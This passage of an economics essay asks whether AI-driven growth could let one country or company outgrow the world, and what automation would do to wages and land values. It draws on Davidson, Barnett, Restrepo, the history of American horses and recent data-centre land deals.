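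A lead measured in years gives the same result. A country with 50% more output than another is about 14 years ahead if both grow at 3%. If output eventually doubles every two years, a 14-year lead is seven doublings, so the leader's output is 128 times the other country's. Latham-Proença's delay works in the same way, except that the gap stops widening once growth in his model levels off at 18%.

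Economists disagree widely about whether growth will speed up this much. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho contrast the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2% to American output over ten years, with others who think world output could grow by more than 30% a year.

History gives some support to both sides. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that income per head in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for 150 years, but that growth in world output sped up greatly over the last 10,000 years. One explanation is that for most of that time more output allowed more people to survive, and more people had more ideas. This link between output and ideas broke when richer families began having fewer children, but AI workers could restore it.

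### Would trade keep other countries level?

The equation models each country as growing alone. Davidson argues that when countries trade, growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. Suppose three followers with an output of 1 each trade with one another, while the leader, with an output of 2, stays out. The bloc starts with 3 and reaches 30 in year 30, when the leader has only 5.

A country would therefore need more than half of world output before it could outgrow the rest of the world. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson thinks AGI could raise that share above half, because Britain's share once rose eightfold. An eightfold increase in American output relative to the rest of the world's would bring the US share to about 73%.

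Britain's rise is weak evidence that a country starting at 25% of world output could pass 50%, because that rise took 400 years and ended at 8%.

An alliance could start much closer to the threshold. Davidson's figures for the United States, the EU, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5%, a majority so thin that the bloc would lose it if Australia alone stayed out.

No country is self-sufficient. Making advanced chips takes many steps in different countries and requires machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to work out how to replace what it now gets from other countries.

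Davidson replies that a country with more than half of world output could withstand the damage from a break in trade. If a sudden break cut every country's output to a third, the leader would still have more than half of the total and be growing faster than the rest. It could also reduce trade gradually, or threaten to end it to negotiate better terms. If output were doubling every few weeks, the leader might recover its losses within months.

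### Could other countries copy the technology?

Davidson finds technological diffusion the most convincing objection. Copying something is easier than inventing it, and a leader can rarely sell a product without revealing something about how it works. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly with methods that American companies had developed. When OpenAI announced its earlier o1 model, even a graph of the model's performance helped others reproduce it. Developers can also train a new model on the answers of an existing one, and engineers can take apart a robot or a chip.

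The leading country's own companies would spread the technology to make money. Most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn a lot by working with foreign manufacturers. Davidson imagines American AI telling workers in German factories how to build better robots, which would then build more robots in Germany.

To stop this, the US government would have to ban sales that made Americans richer. Davidson thinks a leading country could outgrow the world only through such a large, coordinated effort. He can imagine one by a small group after a coup, or by the United States and its allies against authoritarian rivals. He considers diffusion the most uncertain part of his argument.

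In the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a copy of the essay on the forum LessWrong, Davidson has a long exchange with Kokotajlo, whose work on the Spanish conquests came up earlier. Kokotajlo thinks technology would spread to other countries too slowly to matter. If AI made progress 100 times faster in one country, people elsewhere would still copy at human speed. If their engineers took a year to reproduce a product, it would by then be a century out of date by today's pace of invention.

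He also expects fewer leaks. People who know a company's secrets can sell them or take them to another employer. If AI systems did all the research, no human would know the important secrets, and spies would have nobody to recruit. On this view, even a small country with a head start of months or years could outgrow the rest of the world, as long as nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

Davidson replies that AI would speed up copying as well as invention, because someone copying a technology starts with more clues than its inventor had. Kokotajlo accepts this if the followers have similar AI, but he expects the leader to keep its best systems for itself. Much of their disagreement is about whether a country such as Germany could buy or build AI nearly as good as the leader's.

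Davidson concedes that a six-month lead could be enormous during very rapid progress in AI software. He compares it to having perhaps 1,000 times as many researchers, who also think four times as fast and are much smarter. But he expects this progress to slow eventually. A country that had fallen behind, such as Germany, could then get AI of about the same quality, and it might still catch up if building robots and factories took many more years. The leader would keep its lead only if its factories and robots multiplied fast enough to give it most of the world's useful capital before then.

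Davidson and Kokotajlo also disagree about how much other companies could demand from the leading AI company. Davidson argues that ASML could refuse a poor offer, wait six months and work with the runner-up. Kokotajlo thinks the leader could buy ASML, hire away its staff, steal its data or pay its suppliers to build rival machines. Davidson answers that ASML keeps important secrets offline and in its employees' heads, and that its suppliers would need many months to replace what it has built.

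Davidson adds that even if Germany could not copy the new robots, companies would build many of them on German soil. Kokotajlo replies that European colonisers also built mines, plantations and railways on other people's land, often through peaceful trade. The comparison fits absorption better than displacement, because Germany would keep its people and territory while foreigners owned its most productive capital. Davidson calls the comparison chilling but points out that the German government could tax the robots, whoever owned them. Most colonies had no government of their own that could do this. Kokotajlo agrees that such taxes would bring in a substantial share of the profits if the leading country allowed them, but he doubts that Germany could buy the best AI with the money.

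### Would a dominant bloc hold together, and could it dominate?

The members of a bloc that outgrew everyone else would have learned how to do the same to one another. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of world output. If 51 of them form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might refuse to join the bloc.

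He suggests that they might go ahead anyway if members shared an ideology, accepted the risk, or used AI to make promises they could not break. A single country would have less to fear, because its government could stop one half of the economy from abandoning the other. One commenter on the LessWrong copy doubts this, arguing that a government gets much of its power from its population and might be unable to restrain a very rich minority once the population was poor.

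Even a much larger economy might not give a country control over others. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace wrote to Davidson that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot impose its will on either because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson accepts that he overlooked this. He thinks a large enough technological lead might eventually let a country disable its rivals' weapons, but calls that more speculative. He also suggests that whoever is ahead could make a temporary advantage permanent by claiming resources in space.

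### Could one company do it?

A company is easier to coordinate than a country, so it could more easily refuse sales that would help its rivals. Davidson considers it unlikely but plausible that a company could outgrow the rest of the world.

To outgrow the rest of the world, a company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. It might get one by automating AI research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's computing power. It would also have to keep governments from breaking it up or taking it over. No company is close to such a monopoly now, since the three largest developers use similar amounts of computing power.

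With a monopoly on AI, the company would control nearly all the world's cognitive labour, but it would still need factories, robots and power stations. Davidson puts the world's physical capital at about $400 trillion, or four times the world's annual output. He supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion of this capital, roughly a year's worldwide investment in data centres, and has nine months before a rival catches up in AI.

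If the company's capital doubled every month, it would reach 2⁹ × $1 trillion, or $512 trillion, after the nine months, which is more than the rest of the world has. If it doubled once a year, it would reach only about $1.7 trillion in that time. At that rate, the company would need more than eight and a half years from the start to pass $400 trillion, even if nobody else built anything.

Davidson originally thought the company was unlikely to succeed because he expected capital to double only about once a year soon after AGI. One commenter asked why he counted from the arrival of AGI, when later and more capable AI might build much faster. Davidson agreed that he should count from later, once the burst of software progress had slowed. He now finds the scenario more plausible, though still unlikely. In the version he considers most likely to work, the company has a lead of about six months,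 $250 billion of physical capital and robots that double monthly at first and then faster. Doubling monthly throughout would turn $250 billion into only $16 trillion in six months, so the company's success depends almost entirely on the doubling speeding up.

### How quickly does AI spread now?

Open-weight models provide the best current evidence on copying. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable computers can run the model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago the best closed models reached the scores that open ones have now. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

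Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six to seven months in cybersecurity.

These gaps are much shorter than the ten-year delay in Latham-Proença's model, and they suggest that a lead in AI models is hard to keep. But the comparisons include only released models, and a developer could keep a much better one to itself. A gap of 93 days would also matter more if progress sped up. At ten times today's pace, the leader would make as much progress in 93 days as it now makes in about two and a half years.

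Governments could restrict open models too. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. In October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licences for open-source exports, so it would probably slow the spread of Chinese models rather than stop it.

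Hardware spreads more slowly than models. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in October 2023 and December 2024, according to the Council of Economic Advisers. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. Davidson's argument implies this kind of pressure to sell.

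Chinese developers have come within about three months of the frontier despite the controls. The controls may do more to limit how much AI China can run. The United States has about seven times as much AI computing capacity as China, so it could run many more copies of an equally good model. In an economy where AI does most of the work, that would be like having a much larger workforce.

AI use varies even more between countries. The Council reports that middle-income countries accounted for half of the world's generative AI use in 2024, more than their share of the world economy. Low-income countries, with more than 600 million people, accounted for less than 1%. Many people there lack electricity, internet access or AI that works well in their language.

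Even these figures may overstate how far AI has reached into production, because they count students and hobbyists as well as businesses. Earlier technologies also showed a gap between arrival and use. Research by Comin and Mestieri on 25 technologies in 139 countries, cited by Coefficient Giving, found that the delay before new technologies arrive has been shrinking. The internet reached poor countries only about six years after rich ones. But the gap in how intensively countries use the technologies they have has been growing.

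## Would the stronger party gain more by trading with the weaker or by replacing them?

An AI owner who could do everything better than a villager might still gain by trading with him. The economist David Ricardo explained why in 1817, and some economists think the same reasoning, known as comparative advantage, will keep people in work however good machines become. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* quotes Joel Mokyr and two colleagues, who wrote in 2015 that comparative advantage "strongly suggests that most workers will still have useful tasks to perform". But a much stronger party may also be able to take what the weaker one has, instead of trading with it or leaving it alone.

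### Comparative advantage

A country has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than its trading partner does. Yudkowsky's 2024 essay illustrates this with two imaginary countries.

| Hours of work needed | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| 15 buns | 4 | 10 |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania. But Freedonia gives up 2.25 buns for each hot dog it makes, while Sylvania gives up only 1.5.

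Suppose each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia has to work 26 hours and Sylvania 50. With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Both end up with 30 of each, but Freedonia works only 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

Both countries do better by trading than they would alone. This result assumes that both go on existing, keep their land and can refuse to trade. If Freedonia could invade Sylvania, it would also have to compare trade with conquest, and Ricardo's theorem does not cover that comparison.

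Suppose Freedonia has plenty of robots but no spare farmland. Trade with Sylvania saves it one hour of work, but its robots could make another 30 hot dogs and 30 buns in 26 hours on Sylvania's farms. If robots cost little to run, the farms are worth far more to Freedonia than the trade. Freedonia would then gain by taking them unless it would lose too much in the fighting, as in the raid-or-trade model.

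Whether the stronger party gained more from trade or replacement depended on what the weaker group could produce and what newcomers could do with the land without them. Yudkowsky makes the same point when he remarks that Native Americans' labour was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than their land. The Choctaw could pay in deerskins only while there were deer, whereas the British in India continued to need the population's taxes and soldiers.

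### What a much larger economy gains from trade

Freedonia and Sylvania are about the same size, but an automated economy might become many times larger than the human one. Restrepo points out in *We Won't be Missed* (2025) that a large enough country keeps making both goods, so its own costs set the price.

If Freedonia were a thousand times larger, Sylvania could supply only a tiny fraction of its hot dogs. Freedonians would make the rest themselves, giving up 2.25 buns for each one, and competition among buyers would push the price of Sylvania's hot dogs up to that level. Sylvania could then get its 30 buns for about 13 hot dogs and would work 43 hours instead of 50. Freedonia would save no time, because it takes eight hours to make either 30 buns or 13 hot dogs.

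Sylvania, the smaller country, therefore gets all the gains from trade for as long as the trade continues. But Freedonia would lose almost nothing by ending it, so even a small profit from Sylvania's farms could make taking them worthwhile.

Yudkowsky gives a similar example of selling an Oreo cookie to the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77. The cookie might be worth that much to Arnault, but he would not pay $77 if a shop sold the same cookie for less. Likewise, AI owners would not pay a person more for a job than it would cost to have a machine do it.

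### Ants

People who doubt that advanced AI would trade with humans sometimes point out that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks this comparison is misleading because ants could do many useful jobs. She lists 19, including cleaning the inside of pipes and checking buildings for smoke. She estimates that a colony of a million ants might sweep the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 worth of food a day, which is probably less than a human cleaner would charge.

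Grace argues that we don't hire ants because we can't explain the job to them or agree on a payment. AI systems can talk to people, and AI owners are people, so this obstacle would not prevent trade. She concedes that humans may eventually be less useful to AI than ants could be to us, because ants can reach places we can't, whereas AI might be able to do everything humans do.

Her list also includes ants leaving our houses before we kill them. If ants could understand that offer, accepting it would leave both them and the homeowner better off, but the ants would still lose their home. Many Native nations signed treaties on much the same terms. Communication makes a bargain more likely than a massacre, but it does not ensure that the weaker side keeps its land.

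### Can a trading partner live on what it earns?

Even without the threat of force, a trading partner has to earn enough to stay alive. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* gives the example of a farmer with a horse and a tractor. In a day, the horse can plough one acre or haul one ton five miles. The tractor can plough five acres or haul one ton 50 miles.

The horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing. If it ploughs an acre a day, the tractor can do another ten ton-miles of haulage. If haulage earns 10 cents a ton-mile, the horse brings in an extra $1 a day. The farmer should keep the horse if it costs 80 cents a day to keep, but he does better without it if it costs $1.50, even though its comparative advantage is the same.

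Matthew Barnett applies this reasoning to people in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, a January 2025 essay for Epoch AI. He argues that people could always find some kind of work after AGI, but that the work might not pay enough to buy food. He puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100 years.

His argument starts from the effect of adding workers to a fixed amount of land. Suppose output is

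Y = A × T^s × L^(1 − s),

where A is the level of technology, T is land, L is labour and s is the share of income that goes to landowners. In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker adds to output:

wage = (1 − s) × A × (T/L)^s.

If AI systems can do any job a person can, and there are enough of them to multiply effective labour by 1,000, wages fall by a factor of 1,000^s.

| Land's share of income | Output | Wage | Rent per acre |
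|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 126 times as high | Down 87%, or about eightfold | 126 times as high |
| 5% | 708 times as high | Down 29% | 708 times as high |

The 5% row is closer to natural resources' share of income today. However, this formula keeps land's share constant, and that share could rise greatly in an economy with plenty of everything else. If land starts with 5% of income but the elasticity of substitution between land and labour is 0.5, multiplying labour by 1,000 raises land's share to 98% and cuts wages about 2,600-fold. If the elasticity is 2, wages fall by only 5%. The result depends mostly on how easily an AI economy could make do with less land, and today's income shares are a poor guide to that.

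Land becomes much less affordable even when wages hardly fall. In both rows of the table, rents rise 1,000-fold relative to wages. A worker who now spends a tenth of his wages renting a plot would need 100 times his wages to keep it. Food prices need not rise as much, because farmers could use better technology to grow more on each acre. But Barnett warns that landowners could use land for computers that run more AI, so wages might not buy enough food to live on.

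### How technology and capital could keep wages up

Wages rise in proportion to improvements in technology. If land's share is 5%, technology has to improve by about 41% to offset the thousandfold increase in labour. At 2% a year, that takes 17 years. If land's share is 30%, it takes about 105 years.

The number of AI workers could keep growing. If effective labour grew by 30% a year, technology would have to improve by 1.3% a year to hold wages steady with land receiving 5% of income, and by 8.2% a year with land receiving 30%. A rate of 1.3% is ordinary by historical standards, but 8.2% is much faster than today's progress, though AI might make it possible by doing research. Better technology would not make land cheaper relative to workers' wages, because in this model it raises rents as much as wages.

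Capital matters too, particularly in the early years. Suppose labour receives 60% of income, capital 35% and land 5%. If effective labour grows a thousandfold while the number of factories, roads and machines stays the same, wages fall about 16-fold. If capital also grows a thousandfold, wages fall by only 29%, the same as in the table. Barnett thinks AI could multiply faster than other capital at first. The world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would take a huge amount of construction and many permits.

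In Korinek and Suh's model of the transition to AGI, wages also depend on this race between automation and capital growth. Wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024).

Barnett expects technology to keep wages up for many years, perhaps well after AGI arrives. He is pessimistic about the long run because physical limits must eventually slow progress, and AI workers could keep multiplying after that. Productivity growth of just 1% a year would, over 30,000 years, multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

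This argument supports an eventual fall in wages much better than it supports a fall by 2125. Barnett thinks technology is still far from its limits, so his forecast for the next 100 years relies on AI quickly making most of the remaining progress, or on shortages of land, energy or other capital having a large effect sooner.

In the past, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because workers starved, labour became scarce, and wages recovered. AI workers would remove this floor, because they could take the jobs of people who died or gave up looking for work. Wages could then stay at whatever it costs to run an AI that does the same job.

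Barnett is forecasting wages and remains broadly optimistic about how people will live. People could get money from investments, the state or charity. But anyone who relied on these would no longer be supporting themselves through trade, so comparative advantage would not protect them.

### The price of a replacement

In Restrepo's model, AI can eventually do every kind of work, given enough computing power. He distinguishes bottleneck work, without which the economy cannot keep growing, from supplementary work, which could stay at its present level without limiting growth. Energy production is a likely bottleneck, while crafts and hospitality may be supplementary. In the long run, AI does at least some of every kind of bottleneck work, and people may continue to do some kinds of supplementary work without AI.

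If all work is a bottleneck and everyone has the same skills, output becomes

Y = A × (Q + cH),

where Q is the stock of computing power, H is the number of workers, c is the computing power needed to replace one worker, and A is what a unit of computing power can produce. A worker's wage is A × c, the value of the computing power that the worker saves. People who do supplementary work earn even less than it would cost to replace them, since otherwise an employer would use AI.

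Suppose an hour of a chip's time is worth $20, and an AI system needs two hours of it to match an hour of an accountant's work. The accountant can earn $40 an hour. If better software later does the same work in six minutes of chip time, the accountant can earn only $2, unless chip time has become more valuable. In Restrepo's model, software eventually stops improving, so wages stop falling, while computing power keeps growing. If the stock of computing power equals the amount needed to replace all workers, workers receive half of income. When the stock is 99 times that amount, they receive 1%, even though each worker earns the same as before.

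Restrepo nevertheless finds that total wages would be higher than before AGI. He imagines a small but representative group of workers who set up a zone without AI and produce as people did before. They could earn their old wages there, so in a competitive economy workers as a group must earn at least as much outside the zone.

The zone would need land, though, and its members would have to outbid AI owners for it. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails if output depends on scarce resources other than computing power and human skill. But he argues that AI could help increase the supply of land and energy, and that the combined total of wages and income from these resources would still rise. That total could rise, however, while people who own no land become poorer. Restrepo is therefore optimistic about wages and Barnett pessimistic mainly because Restrepo expects fixed resources to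 matter less.

In *Discussion*, a commentary on the chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider the benefit to workers much less certain. Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no AI, but today's workers already use partly automated systems and could lose from further automation. Past automation has tended to lower wages when machines took over the most expert part of a job. Thompson and his co-authors also doubt that AI owners would have to pay workers the full value of their output once inequality had given the owners overwhelming political power.

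The three economists expect the change to take longer than Restrepo's long-run results might suggest. They cite a 2024 study of computer vision systems, which found that people would remain cheaper for many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. The study covers only one older technology, but it suggests that AI owners could have the ability to replace a worker long before doing so saves money.

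### Are people and AI too different to be rivals?

Tabarrok (2025) argues in *What About The Horses?* that Barnett's model wrongly treats AI as a perfect substitute for people. An AI might do the work of 1,000 software engineers but only two economists. Even workers with and without degrees are imperfect substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of just under 2. People could therefore specialise in the work where AI's advantage is smallest.

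Barnett's result could reverse if AI workers are imperfect substitutes for people. In the example with a land share of 30%, wages fall eightfold because AI workers are perfect substitutes. If the elasticity of substitution between people and AI workers is 2 instead, adding 1,000 AI workers for each person roughly quadruples wages. In this model, more AI raises wages whenever the elasticity is less than 1 divided by land's share of income, or 3.3 in this case.

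But Restrepo's model limits that rise. Once AI does even a small part of the economists' work, no employer will pay an economist more than the cost of getting the same work from AI. A human economist who is half as productive as an AI economist can earn at most half of what the AI costs to run. Tabarrok's imperfect substitution keeps wages well above that cost only while AI cannot do some of the necessary work. His argument is strong for today's AI, whose abilities are very uneven, but much weaker for full automation.

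Tabarrok accepts that his argument could fail. His worst case is fairly expensive robots with human-like intelligence, which would take many jobs without speeding up technological progress or making society much richer. He also worries that people might spend most of their income on status goods in virtual worlds, where AI could make everything.

### Where would the savings go?

When AI makes something cheaper, the people who buy it have money left over. Albrecht (2026) argues in *You are not a horse* that people would become economically useless only if none of that money paid for human work anywhere in the supply chain. Money spent on a cup of coffee, for example, pays a barista, a roaster, a truck driver and a farmer.

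Historically, spending has moved towards human work. About two-thirds of American consumer spending now goes to services, whereas in 1929 most went to goods. Albrecht cites a study that attributes more than three-quarters of such shifts to people getting richer, and the rest to changes in prices. He also finds that workers receive 67% of the value added in the industries that use the most software, compared with 55% in those that use the least.

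This evidence comes from a time when only people could provide most services. Software companies pay a lot in wages because they need programmers, and a richer family that spends more on healthcare may want better health rather than a human doctor. Restrepo asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch, and most parents probably would not.

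Albrecht also estimates how low the labour share could go. If AI took over 85% of spending and workers received at least 30% of the remaining 15%, labour would still get at least 4.5% of income. He calls this the lowest possible bound, but its reliability depends on the two percentages he assumes. If labour now receives 60% of income, total income would have to grow more than 13-fold before a 4.5% share paid workers as much as they earn today. A fully automated economy might well grow that much, but this would not help workers rent land if rents grew even faster.

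Customers might always want artists and performers to be human. Thompson and his co-authors add athletes, whose struggle is much of what spectators pay to see. Horses still have a few jobs of this kind, including racing and giving pony rides.

### American horses

Machines that could do some of a horse's work did not reduce the need for horses at first. A horse could pull about 50 times as much on a canal as on a road, and cheaper transport led people to send more goods. When the railway opened between Liverpool and Manchester, daily coaches on that route fell from 29 in early 1830 to one in 1833. But passengers and goods still needed horses to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in British transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

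Tractors and lorries eventually took over nearly all of that work. The number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001, *Reshaping the Landscape*). By 1954 farms had more tractors (4.7 million) than horses and mules (about 4.1 million), according to census figures reported by Southeast AgNet (2026). Albrecht puts the number of farm horses and mules at roughly 3 million in 1960, almost 90% below the peak.

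The first commercial petrol tractors went on sale in 1902, according to White's *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* (2008), but the horse population kept growing for another 16 years. Early tractors were too heavy and clumsy to work among growing crops. High demand for horses in 1915 was therefore poor evidence about their future, and today's high employment may be equally poor evidence about what AGI would do to jobs.

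Horses also became cheaper to feed as the price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, partly because tractors reduced demand for it. But horses still needed stables, vets and much of the farmer's time, which may be why farmers replaced them anyway. People could face a similar problem if AI made most goods cheap but housing and land expensive.

As motor transport grew, the horse population must have shrunk largely because farmers bred fewer replacements. Yudkowsky writes that the horses were sent to glue factories, but this is mostly wrong about the early decades. In 1940, federally inspected plants slaughtered only 6% of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms, and the share stayed below half even at its later peak. Many farmers kept their old animals out of affection.

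In less than half a century, most of the land that had fed American horses and mules went to other uses. They ate the crops from about 93 million acres in 1915, but from only 5 million in 1960. Around 1910, farm horses and mules also grazed the equivalent of 80 million acres of pasture, and farmers later turned most of it over to cattle.

The same tractors also replaced people. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 they were saving the annual labour of at least 1.7 million farm workers. But millions of people who left farming found other work, according to White, while horses had no other work to move into. Full automation would take away most of this advantage that people had over horses.

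People also decide for themselves whether to have children, whereas farmers decided how many horses to breed. Horses never owned the fields that fed them, so a farmer who bought a tractor could plant wheat where he used to grow oats without needing the horses' consent or paying them rent.

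## Would owning land and natural resources protect people without AI?

Unlike horses, people can own the land that feeds them, and many live in countries with oil, minerals or sunny deserts. If AI owners need these resources and cannot make more of them, they will have to buy or rent them. A villager who owns a hillside could then live on rent long after his labour had lost its value, provided that courts still enforced his title.

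### Why owners of scarce things could gain

Suppose machines multiply everything the economy uses a hundredfold, except natural resources. How much their owners gain depends on how easily producers can make do with less land, energy and minerals, which the elasticity of substitution measures. If resources start with 3% of income, the production function used earlier for capital and labour gives these results:

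| Elasticity between resources and everything else | Total output | Resources' share of income | Resource owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 times as high | 76% | About 630 times as high |
| 1 | 87 times as high | 3% | 87 times as high |
| 2 | 95 times as high | 0.3% | 10 times as high |

Resource owners get richer in every row. But with an elasticity of 2, everyone else's combined income grows about 97-fold, so resource owners fall far behind and could be outbid for anything scarce that they do not already own.

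### What natural resources earn today

Trammell and Patel take their figure of about 5% of world income from Eden and Kuruc's *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size* (2024). The figure covers cropland, pasture, timber, minerals and fossil fuels. The share has stayed below 5% for half a century without a clear trend, and was recently about 3%. Including urban land would raise it considerably, but most of that land's value comes from the people and businesses nearby.

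The share stayed steady even though the world's population doubled in that time and its stock of machines and buildings grew faster still, while the use of farmland, timber and fresh water grew much less. If resources had been hard to replace, their owners should have received a growing share of income. Eden and Kuruc conclude that the elasticity is close to 1.

Their conclusion is about human populations near today's size, and they have little confidence that it applies to much larger ones. Adding billions of AI workers would make the population much larger. If resources became half as plentiful relative to everything else, the elasticity would have to be about 0.2 or lower for their share to reach 30%. If they became a hundred times scarcer, an elasticity of 0.64 would be enough, and evidence from the past 50 years cannot rule out that value.

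Research that Eden and Kuruc cite also suggests that resources can be very hard to replace in the short run, but that their share of income can still stay flat in the long run because high prices lead inventors to find ways of using less. AI that sped up invention might hold down resource owners' income in the same way.

Poor countries would get only part of that income. Even if every natural resource in the world belonged to the poorest countries, Trammell and Patel think it would probably be a long time before those countries received more than 5% of world income. They add, citing Piketty, that foreigners own much of the developing world's resources, including about half of South Africa's. If foreigners owned half of the resources everywhere, the 5% would shrink to 2.5%.

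### Why the share could stay low and then approach 100%

Today, a company that wants to build another factory is more likely to run short of skilled workers than of land. Robots would remove that shortage. Trammell and Patel argue that automated factories could be built almost anywhere, including where nobody lives, so owners of ordinary land would compete to attract them and rents would stay low.

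That would change once solar panels and factories had filled most of the usable land. Another robot would add little without somewhere to put it and energy to run it. Since machines could build more machines cheaply, competition would push down the income from each one. Trammell and Patel presume that the share of income going to owners of land, energy and minerals would then approach 100%.

The delay matters because people need money to live on in the meantime. If investments in automated industry return 20% a year, a rent of $1,000 due in 30 years is worth only about $4 today. Land could therefore be cheap even if everyone knew it would eventually be valuable. An owner who sold early and reinvested the money would do as well as one who waited, but one who sold to buy food or pay debts, as many Māori and Choctaw did, would miss the gain.

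A typical house would give its owner little of that gain, because little of its price is for the land itself. Most of the price is for a building that wears out and a location near jobs, shops and other people. Trammell and Patel expect both to matter less in an automated economy, though they make an exception for places the very rich would want for themselves, such as the world's most beautiful beach.

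A house would still protect its owner from rising rents, which may matter more to most families than a share of the gains, but tenants would have neither that protection nor a share.

### What AI needs now

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Consumption by data centres built mainly for AI rose by 50%. The IEA expects data centres to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, slightly more than Japan uses today. Their share of world electricity use would rise from 1.5% to about 3%.

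Data centres need very little land by comparison. A planned campus in Abu Dhabi would fit 5 gigawatts of data centres into 10 square miles (26 square kilometres). At that density, all the data centres the IEA expects in 2030 would fit inside Singapore. Generating their power takes more room. A solar farm produces roughly 10 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, so supplying their 950 terawatt-hours a year would require about 11,000 square kilometres of solar farms, an area about the size of Jamaica. That is 0.02% of the world's farmland and pasture.

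If demand kept doubling every five years, the solar farms would take about 27 years after 2030 to cover 1% of farmland and pasture, but only another 33 years or so to cover all of it. If demand doubled every year, they would cover all of this land in about 12 years. Better chips, other sources of power or a slowdown in growth could make this calculation badly wrong, but it shows how land could go from plentiful to scarce quite suddenly.

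A data centre's water use mainly affects the area around it. Some facilities use hundreds of thousands of gallons a day for cooling, and those that use less water generally need more electricity. Data centres also need critical minerals for power electronics and batteries. The IEA warns that some of these minerals come from only a few producers, notably in China, and governments have already restricted trade in some of them.

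So far, owners of natural resources have not been the main winners from AI. The IEA found that AI has not caused a general rise in energy companies' share prices since the launch of ChatGPT, because its demand is too small compared with the whole energy sector. The companies whose share prices became more closely tied to AI include makers of gas turbines and electrical equipment. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025. Power equipment is scarce now, but factories can make more of it, so the scarcity may not last.

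### Who gains when a data centre arrives?

In Salem Township, Pennsylvania, 96 landowners jointly sold about 1,700 acres to a data centre developer, according to Go Lackawanna's *96 Salem Twp. landowners complete historic 1,700-acre sale*. Columbia Scanner's *Massive data center buyouts leave some homeowners worried about the future* (2026) puts the price at about $540 million. That is over $300,000 an acre, more than 300 times the price of Montana pasture. Because the owners sold as a group, the buyer could not play them off against one another, as William Henry Harrison had done with the Delaware and the Piankashaw. Some people who lived near the site received no offer.

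The residents of Saline Township, a Michigan farming community of 2,277 people, had less control. In September 2025 the township board voted 4–1 against rezoning farmland for a data centre. Two days later the developer, Related Digital, sued the township alongside landowners, arguing that it was illegally excluding a legitimate use of land. The township's lawyers warned that it might have to pay heavy damages, and it settled within weeks.

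Under the terms listed by Planet Detroit (2025), Related Digital agreed to pay $4 million to preserve farmland, $2 million for community projects and $8 million for fire services. It also accepted a noise limit and agreed not to use water for cooling. It estimated that the project would bring the township at least $1.6 million a year in tax and local schools $8 million. The companies also promised 450 jobs on the site, according to Michigan Public's *Saline Township data center* (2026).

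Oracle, which will use the data centre, later valued the project at $43 billion, so the $14 million in payments is about 0.03% of that. Oracle requested a 50% tax cut for 12 years based on that valuation. The township approved a much smaller tax break, based on a value of $4.8 billion, and reserved the right to reclaim the money if the developer broke its promises, according to Michigan Public's *Saline Township approves smaller-than-planned tax breaks for Open AI data center* (2026).

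In both townships, people who owned the land the developer wanted could make a lot of money, while their neighbours depended on what the local government could negotiate. Owners can also refuse to sell, as a Kentucky family did when it was offered $26 million for its farmland, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kentucky family snubs $26 million offer to convert their farmland*.

Many Native nations in the United States, acting as governments, now face the same choice. *AI's data-centre land rush reaches Native reservations* (Stan, 2026) describes communities divided between hopes of income and fears of "data colonialism". By August 2026, some tribes had rejected large data centres, others had welcomed them and others had paused development to study it, according to Turtle Talk's *Data Centers in Indian Country* (2026). Tribes can now refuse as a group, which is a major change from the allotment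 era, but only on the small part of their land that they still hold.

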